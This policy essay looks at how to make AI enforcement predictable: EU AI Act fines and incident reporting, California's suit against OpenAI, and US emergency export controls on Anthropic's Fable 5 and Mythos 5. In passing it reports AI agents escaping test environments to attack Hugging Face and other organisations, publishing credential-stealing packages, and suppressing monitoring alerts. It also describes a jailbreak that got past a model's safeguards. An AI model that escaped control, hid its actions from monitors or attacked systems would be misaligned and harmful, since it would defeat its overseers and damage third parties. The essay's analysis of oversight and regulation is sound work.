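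Under this schedule, Congress could still repeal the duty sooner, but the duty's opponents would have to pass a law instead of blocking renewal. One drawback of promising certainty is that developers may have to pay for several more years of audits that have proved useless.

Some facilities will take longer than expected to build, so the law should also cover projects in progress when Congress decides to end the duty. From 2013, wind farms could qualify for the credit by starting production within two years of its expiry, and in 2016 the government extended this window to four years. Chen notes that the longer window gave developers less reason to rush. An audit law could similarly commit federal agencies to buying testing from an unfinished facility for a few years after the duty ends.

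## Making routine enforcement predictable

In 2026 the EU kept its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on schedule while postponing other parts of the Act. In December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could be sure whether those rules covered what their models had done that summer. Firms can face uncertainty even when a statute doesn't change, because the regulator decides how to interpret it, which cases to pursue and how large a fine to impose.

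### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

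On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as responding that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on either incident, because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

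The OpenAI case fits neither view neatly. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) explains that the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, after the incident had begun and before the agents got into Hugging Face.

A sensible rule would exempt the test itself but hold the developer responsible once its model acts on other people's computers. Developers might test less if every test could lead to a fine, but a full exemption would give them less reason to contain their models.

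The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) stated that the duties were binding throughout that year and that the Commission would fine developers who were not fully compliant when its powers began. That would include a developer that still hadn't corrected a poor risk assessment in August 2026. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a developer for a violation that ended in July 2026.

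The Act's bans on certain uses of AI had a similar gap. *Two EU countries probe AI Act's bans, but legal challenges loom* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that two member states had begun investigating possible violations before any penalties applied. A legislature that gives firms a year without enforcement should state whether regulators can later penalise them for what they did that year.

### Guidance and the duty to report incidents

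Guidance is usually the easiest way to make enforcement predictable, because the regulator answers a question once for every firm. The Commission's guidelines settle a question about synthetic data that the American state laws leave open. Computing power used to generate such data counts toward the EU's threshold, even if the developer discarded some of it, unless the data is publicly available. Developers can also estimate their computing power with a margin of error of up to 30%.

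The guidelines are less clear about incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products built on models, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the models themselves. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, an incident is serious if it leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
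- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI may have had nothing to report.

The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". This phrase might cover only attacks on a model. The Institute argues that it also covers attacks by a model, partly because the Commission's examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

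OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suspects the unclear duty to report is part of the reason. If so, the ambiguity has already kept information about dangerous behaviour from the regulator.

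A California executive order calls for a new definition of a reportable incident, which gives the state a chance to write a clearer reporting duty. The Institute recommends that developers report any autonomous cyberattack, escape from the developer's controls or theft of unreleased model weights, whether or not it causes harm. Engineers can observe these events, whereas under the current law they sometimes have to judge whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

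Detailed guidance can encourage firms to do only what it lists. The Commission reduced this problem in its guidance on computing power by stating a general rule and then giving examples. The rule is that developers should count all computing power that contributed to a model's capabilities, so computing power used for a new training technique counts even before anyone has listed the technique. A regulator can also publish the standard but keep the dates of its inspections secret.

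The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines, so firms can't rely on them. It should promise not to fine a developer for conduct that followed the version in force at the time.

### Answers before a developer acts

Some questions concern only one developer. American taxpayers with an unusual question can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a private ruling on a planned transaction. They can rely on the ruling if they described the facts accurately. The agency publishes the ruling with the names removed.

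The AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and uses its formal powers when these are not enough. A dialogue can solve a problem quickly, but it doesn't give the developer a ruling to rely on, and rivals don't learn what the Office said. A developer planning to test the hacking ability of an unreleased model, for example, would benefit from a written answer on whether the research exemption applies.

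A company might describe its plans selectively to get a favourable ruling, or keep relying on the ruling after its models have become more dangerous. The ruling should therefore protect only the conduct the company described, and should lapse after a year or when the model passes a stated capability threshold. If the regulator waited six months before publishing a ruling, other developers would still learn from it, but each would have a reason to request its own instead of waiting for another company's.

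Rulings also require experts who could otherwise work on investigations, and the AI Office may not have enough of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What signing the EU code gives a developer

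A safe harbour protects a firm from penalty if it follows a stated course of conduct. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a weaker version. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

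| | Developer that follows the code | Developer that uses its own method |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the code | Must explain why its measures are enough |
| Supervision | Focuses on whether it keeps to the code | May include more requests for information and access to models |
| Fines | Commission may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor | No equivalent promise |

The code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. Formal European standards will create one once they exist. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code and still face possible investigations, so signing has not removed the threat of a penalty.

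A stronger safe harbour would give developers more certainty, but it could protect a company that followed every written step while ignoring a danger it knew about. The law can deny protection to such a company, and to any company that misleads the regulator. The steps also need regular updates. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, which may be too slow.

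A separate safe harbour could encourage developers to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI points to aviation, where people who report mistakes receive some protection from sanctions. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Similar limits would stop an AI developer from using a report to escape punishment for recklessness. The Institute also suggests a milder version, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

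### Time to correct a mistake

The EU gave developers time to adjust at several stages. During the first year, the Commission asked developers who expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It also said it would not necessarily treat new signatories as breaking the code if they needed time to implement all its measures.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives developers at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings in a case that could lead to a fine. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus evidence. Developers can also see the documents the findings mention, with trade secrets removed. The regulation appeared on July 21, only 12 days before the enforcement powers began.

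The right to reply doesn't let a developer avoid a fine by fixing a violation. Guaranteeing that option can seriously weaken deterrence. Suppose compliance costs 10 a year, and a firm can always avoid a penalty by complying within 30 days of being caught. The firm saves 10 in every year without an inspection and loses nothing when an inspector arrives. California's privacy law originally gave companies 30 days to correct violations, but voters ended that guarantee starting in 2023.

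A regulator can still give a firm time to correct a first violation if the firm didn't hide it and late compliance does no harm. A missing document often meets these conditions, but releasing an untested model does not, because the developer can no longer test it before the public uses it.

### How a published method narrows the range of fines

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the developer made under the code. Neither the Act nor the July 2026 procedural rules assign numbers to these factors.

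Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion reports a serious security breach two months late. The maximum fine is €600 million, so without a published method for setting fines, the developer has to plan for anything between zero and that amount.

Europe's data protection authorities have published a method for calculating GDPR fines that starts from a percentage of the legal maximum, based on how serious the violation is. An AI regulator could use the same approach, with percentages like the illustrative ones below.

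| Step | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Medium: 10–15% of the maximum | €60–90 million |
| Duration | 5% more for each month | +10% |
| Aggravating factor | Managers ignored an internal warning | +25% |
| Mitigating factor | Developer followed the rest of the code | −15% |
| Mitigating factor | Developer quickly helped the victims | −10% |
| **Fine** | Starting amount plus 10% | **€66–99 million** |

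The developer may not know which factors the regulator will accept. If the regulator accepts both mitigating factors and rejects the aggravating one, the fine could be as low as €51 million. If it does the opposite, the fine could reach €121.5 million. The range is then about €70 million wide instead of €600 million.

The regulator's rating of how serious a violation is affects the fine more than all the adjustments combined. If the regulator rated the late report highly serious and started from 30–50% of the maximum, the range would become €153–405 million. The method should therefore include examples of each level of seriousness, such as a late report that did no harm and one that let an attack continue.

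A company may break a rule if it knows the fine in advance and is willing to pay it. If reporting late helped this developer win a contract that earned it €150 million, a fine of €66–99 million would still leave it better off. Adding the gain to the fine would raise the total to €216–249 million. The regulator could also keep the right to impose a higher fine in exceptional cases, as long as it published its reasons.

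The maximum fine can also change while a case is open. The Act uses turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition law normally means the year before the decision. If a developer's turnover rises from €5 billion one year to €20 billion the next, delaying the decision from December to January could raise the maximum from €150 million to €600 million. A published method could base fines on turnover in the year of the violation instead.

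### Written reasons and equal treatment

An investigation can leave a developer uncertain for years. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them with a decision. It can reopen them if, for example, the developer supplied misleading information or the model's risks change significantly.

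The procedural rules don't require the Commission to publish the decision that closes a case. Other developers may therefore learn that a case has ended but not whether the conduct was lawful. A short public summary would show which facts mattered.

Publishing the reasons for an enforcement decision could expose a security weakness or help a company evade the rules. The Commission can leave out technical details, just as it removes trade secrets from the documents it shows developers. Writing the reasons takes staff time, but a fine deters other developers more effectively if they know what it was for.

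Authorities should also treat similar firms alike or explain the difference. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, a company spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's Claude, for example, had attacked three organisations.

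California may have had good reasons to start with OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 agents took part in the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

An enforcer with few staff can't pursue every violator at once, and if it waited until it could, the worst offender would escape. It can instead publish its criteria for choosing cases, such as the scale of the harm, any concealment and any earlier warnings. If it also published the facts and penalty in each case, outsiders could check whether it follows those criteria.

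### Enforcement through general law in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which were not written for AI. SB 53 might not have helped him much, because the Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53's reporting duty will often miss cases in which an agent escapes and commits a cyberattack. General laws can fill such gaps, which helps deterrence, but companies learn how these laws apply to AI only when a court rules.

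*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", but the penalty was much harder to foresee. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, and the law doesn't fix how a court should count violations. If the court counted each of the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept from the public, the total would be at least $265,000, but if it counted one misleading statement to each of 10 million Californian users, it would be $50 billion.

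A judge can set a lower amount per violation, but the total can still be very large, depending on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

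Other lawsuits have different aims. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. That suit also relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal.

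| Action in 2026 | What a developer could have predicted | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| EU requests for information | When the Commission's powers would begin and the maximum fine | Whether the Act covers internal tests |
| California's suit | That the state could sue over misleading safety claims | Whether a failed test counts as a public nuisance, and how a court would count violations |
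| Eight states' suits | That more states might follow Florida, which sued in June | Which harms a court would blame on a chatbot |
| Nonprofits' suit | That critics might use the unfair competition law | Whether a court would consider halting development |

Unlike the states, the nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property, as California's unfair competition law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by spending staff time on countering a harmful practice. A developer can reasonably treat a court-ordered halt as unlikely, but it can't rule one out from the text of the law.

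These lawsuits also give developers a reason to publish less about safety. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings about AI. A legislature could bar states and private plaintiffs from using a promptly filed incident report as evidence against the company that filed it. Investigators could still prove the same facts from internal records and testimony, so a company couldn't escape punishment for an incident just by reporting it.

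## Limiting emergency powers over AI models

Officials who think a model is dangerous may believe they have no time for guidance, written reasons or a right of reply. In June 2026 the US government used its power over exports to cut off all users' access to two of Anthropic's models, then restored it 18 days later. Congress had never passed a law on when the government may stop an AI model in an emergency, so officials, developers and their customers all had to improvise.

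### From an abandoned order to a voluntary one

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration, which had opposed AI regulation, then began planning a way to examine such models before release. On May 21, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on the subject. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that AI executives had already received invitations to the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

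He signed a nearly identical order on June 2. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was that the government would get early access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Three provisions of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* matter most here:

- **Classified threshold.** Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
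- **Voluntary access.** A developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.
- **No licensing.** Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The last provision protected developers less than it seemed to. It applied only to its own section, and another section left every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. The order also gave developers no rights they could enforce in court.

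### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. The next day, the company published a framework asking Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026).

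The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

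The administration's reasons emerged over the following days. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had given it a report on a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the White House worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5. The government also objected to Anthropic's response to the flaw. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

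Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic also explained that it sets Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get past a filter without reaching anything dangerous.

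If the comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had much to gain from the result. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, and it added the exploit code to its account more than two weeks later. The administration does not seem to have published its own tests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

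Export controls were also badly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, yet the letter would have let the American keep using Fable if Anthropic had been able to tell the two apart.

### OpenAI's restricted launch and the end of the controls

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* says there were about 20, all approved by the White House. The list wasn't public, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

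No legal order seems to have required OpenAI to do this. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that none was necessary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A government that can switch off a model without explanation can get companies to comply with informal requests.

The controls on Anthropic ended on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and computing power for joint research. Separately, it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak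 in over 99% of cases.

The new filter dealt with the reported flaw, but most of the commitments went well beyond that flaw. Davis Wright Tremaine had asked whether officials might use the voluntary reviews to extract concessions. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for almost two years, so it is hard to tell how much the company gave up to get its models back.

### What the restrictions cost

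Three days after its release, Fable became unavailable for almost 19 days. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, which connects software developers to AI models, told its customers it didn't know whether access would return. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair their own security flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks. After Fable came back, its new filter blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

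Even companies that never used either model faced costs. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A bank with foreign programmers would have to decide which of them could use its coding assistant.

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. Even a short delay can be expensive because a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, according to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Willison (2026). If that period lasts 120 days and the model would have earned the same amount every day, losing 19 days costs 16% of the period's earnings. If earnings instead fall steadily to zero over the 120 days, losing the 19 days that begin on the fourth day costs 28%. Anthropic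 probably lost less than this, because new models take time to attract customers and the company's other models stayed available.

Ball also argues that data centre builders assume American AI companies can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. This argument depends on the restrictions lasting. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" in late June, but both Fable and GPT-5.6 were widely available two weeks later. The episode gives investors reason to fear longer restrictions in future, but it is weak evidence that they have already cancelled any investments.

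### Nobody knew the requirements

In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 26, 2026), Ball argued that the voluntary order had turned into compulsory licensing, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. As far as he could tell, not even the administration knew which safety measures would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

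Ball knew the administration well, having co-written its AI Action Plan. He had also proposed, with Ramakrishnan, regulating AI companies instead of individual models. But by then he had an interest in the dispute. On June 18 he had told Axios that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team on policy and internal governance, and he was due to start on July 6 (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). One of the restrictions he criticised was on OpenAI's newest models. His main claim doesn't depend on trusting him, though, since the letter to Anthropic gave no criteria and OpenAI's partners came from a secret list.

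Politico reported on June 27 that the industry wanted formal rules. Constantin (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico the ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises the same Politico article, attributes a very similar comparison to Khan. The comparison would mean more coming from the executives, because many in their industry had backed Trump to avoid Biden's rules, whereas Khan had worked for Biden.

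PYMNTS also reports that industry representatives were wary of asking the White House to explain itself, in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to the big developers described them as "walking on eggshells". If companies are afraid to complain, officials will find it harder to learn about their mistakes.

Without published reasons, people also had to guess at the motive. Steptoe quotes Ball as unable to tell whether the government was attacking Anthropic or was extremely hawkish about security. Anthropic had been in a legal and political fight with the Defense Department since February, so retaliation was at least plausible. The motive matters to rival developers because they could avoid retaliation by staying on good terms with officials, but hawkishness would threaten anyone with a powerful enough model. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence for hawkishness.

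### The case for acting without notice

Some dangers leave no time for consultation. If a jailbreak let people use a popular model for expert-level hacking, anyone who learned it could use it within minutes, and announcing a hearing would alert attackers to it. The developer might respond slowly or disagree in good faith about how serious the flaw was. A shutdown can be reversed after a false alarm, unlike an attack on a hospital. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

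The longer officials want to keep a model offline, the more evidence they should need. Suppose they suspect a flaw that attackers could use to do $5 billion of damage unless the model stays offline until its developer repairs the flaw. Each day offline costs $50 million. If the repair takes one day, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 1%. If it takes 18 days, the shutdown costs $900 million, and the chance has to exceed 18%.

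Officials can also learn a lot in the first few days. In June the most useful check was whether models already on sale could do what the jailbroken Fable had done. Anthropic wrote on the evening of June 12 that it had confirmed this for GPT-5.5, and CAISI could have repeated the test over the weekend. The need for speed may justify a sudden shutdown on a Friday night, but it doesn't explain why the government took two and a half weeks to lift it.

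### What became of the voluntary framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework the June order called for. It did not release the document, the tests or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than two months later the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

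The White House does not appear to have published the framework since then, so in early December outsiders still couldn't tell how many models the NSA had designated or how often developers had given it early access. A developer that has read the framework may be better off than in June, when there seemed to be no written requirements. But its investors and customers are no better off, and neither is a smaller company whose next model might cross the threshold.

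Some details of the review should stay secret, because developers could train models to fail tests they had seen, and attackers might learn where the government thinks networks are weak. But the government could hide the test questions and still publish who decides, how long a review can last, what happens to a model above the threshold and how a developer can contest the result. Publishing the grounds for choosing trusted partners would also address the Center for American Progress's worry that a president could give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election.

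### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic tried to limit this kind of power through legislation. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

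The government would have to prove such a risk to a court. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk they found within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

This would make the government's behaviour far easier to predict. The casualty and damage figures resemble those in California's SB 53, which developers already know, and officials would have to explain themselves to a judge. On the public evidence, they could not have met the test in June.

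Safety advocates objected that officials might not be able to meet it in a real emergency either. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and didn't include everything it would like. Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it would accept. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

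The most important word in the October draft is "imminent". In the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, a catastrophic risk only had to be "foreseeable and material". Suppose a model could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus, but the work would take a year. The harm would not be imminent on the day of release. But if the developer lets people download the model, that day is the last chance to prevent the harm, since nobody can recall the copies. A better test would be whether waiting would remove the chance to prevent the harm. The October draft also leaves out a fourth danger that the June framework named, AI that speeds up the development of more AI.

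The 72-hour reporting deadline is also odd, since it is three times as long as the one SB 53 sets for imminent danger.

The critics' position also has a drawback. Officials can easily stop a model today partly because they can use export controls without publishing their reasons, and they could use the same power against a company they dislike.

### Designing an emergency power

A law can let officials act within hours and still limit what they do afterwards. The table compares the controls on Anthropic with an illustrative alternative.

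| Choice | June 2026 | A limited power |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, with a signed technical finding from CAISI |
| Evidence | No published standard | Reasonable grounds at first, and proof that the danger is more likely than not for any extension |
| Reasons | No specifics in the letter | Written reasons with the order, and a public summary within three days |
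| Length | No announced end date | 14 days, unless a court extends it |
| Appeal | Very limited | Court hearing within three days |
| What ends the order | Commerce's decision, after a list of commitments | Expiry, a court ruling or a successful test of the repair |

**Who may act.** The second signature requires someone with technical knowledge to put a finding in writing, which a judge can examine later. It doesn't make the decision independent, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the head of either body.

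Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily someone could discover it. The criteria are sensible, but companies that write their own scale have a reason to make it lenient, so the regulator should set the passing marks. The comparison with existing tools is especially useful in an emergency because evaluators can do it within hours.

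A 14-day limit on emergency orders has a precedent. When an American federal court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order lapses after at most 14 days, and the court can normally extend it only once without that side's consent. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, the president can both declare an emergency and renew it alone, and presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than 45 years. Officials should also need new evidence before they can issue a second order against the same model. Otherwise they could replace an expired order with an identical one.

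**Appeal.** Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the usual public consultation and court review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Aviation has a better procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline at once, but the airline has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. An AI case might involve classified evidence, so the developer would need lawyers with security clearances. Judges often defer to the government on national security, but they will find it easier to disagree if the statute makes the ruling depend on a factual question, such as whether other models on the market have the same capability.

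To end an emergency order, the developer should have to fix only the danger named in the order. If officials can also ask for research partnerships and computing power, they have a reason to keep the order in force after the danger has passed.

Officials should also have to choose the mildest measure that works, with a total shutdown as the last option. A new filter or closer monitoring may be enough, or the developer could limit the model to approved users.

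These limits would not matter if officials could bypass them. The Center for American Progress proposes disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses. The law should treat informal requests the same way. If an official asks a developer to delay or narrow a release, the law should require the request to be in writing, with reasons and an end date.

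### June 2026 under a limited power

Suppose the limited power had been in force when the White House received Amazon's report, and had been the only way to restrict a model.

| Date | What happened | Under the limited power |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Both models go offline, with no specific reasons | Models may still go offline, but Anthropic receives CAISI's finding |
| June 15 | Models still offline | Court hears both sides and sees the tests on weaker models |
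| June 17 | Models still offline | Models return if the court rules for Anthropic |
| June 26 | Commerce partly restores Mythos 5, and OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6 | Any order against Anthropic expires, and OpenAI receives a written order that ends on July 10 |
| July 1 | Fable returns | Fable has been back for at least five days, unless a court extended the order |
| July 8 | Administration approves GPT-5.6's broad launch | OpenAI's order has two days left |

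The order might never have been issued, because CAISI would have had to sign a finding that the jailbreak gave attackers capabilities that existing tools did not, and a few hours of testing might have shown otherwise. If officials had acted first and tested later, users would still have lost access to Fable that Friday night, but probably for about five days instead of 19.

Most of that gain comes from the court hearing. If the judge had deferred to the government, the time limit alone would have brought Fable back on June 26, only five days earlier than its actual return. The limit would have saved OpenAI no time, because the administration approved the broad launch within 14 days. OpenAI's customers would still have benefited from knowing on June 26 why they had to wait and the latest date the wait would end. A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run could also plan for a two-week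 delay, plus a small chance of a longer one that the government would have to justify in court.

Suppose the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared. Under the limited power, Fable goes offline on June 12, CAISI's tests convince the judge on June 15, and the model stays offline while Anthropic works on a new filter. If the filter isn't ready by June 26, the government has to return to court with stronger evidence, which it should have by then. Under Anthropic's October draft, officials would first have to prove an imminent catastrophe in court, and attackers could keep using the model until the judge ruled.

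The main attacker in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased model inside OpenAI, so a power over releases would not have covered it. An emergency law should therefore also let officials stop a developer from running a dangerous model on its own computers, subject to the same time limit and right to a hearing.
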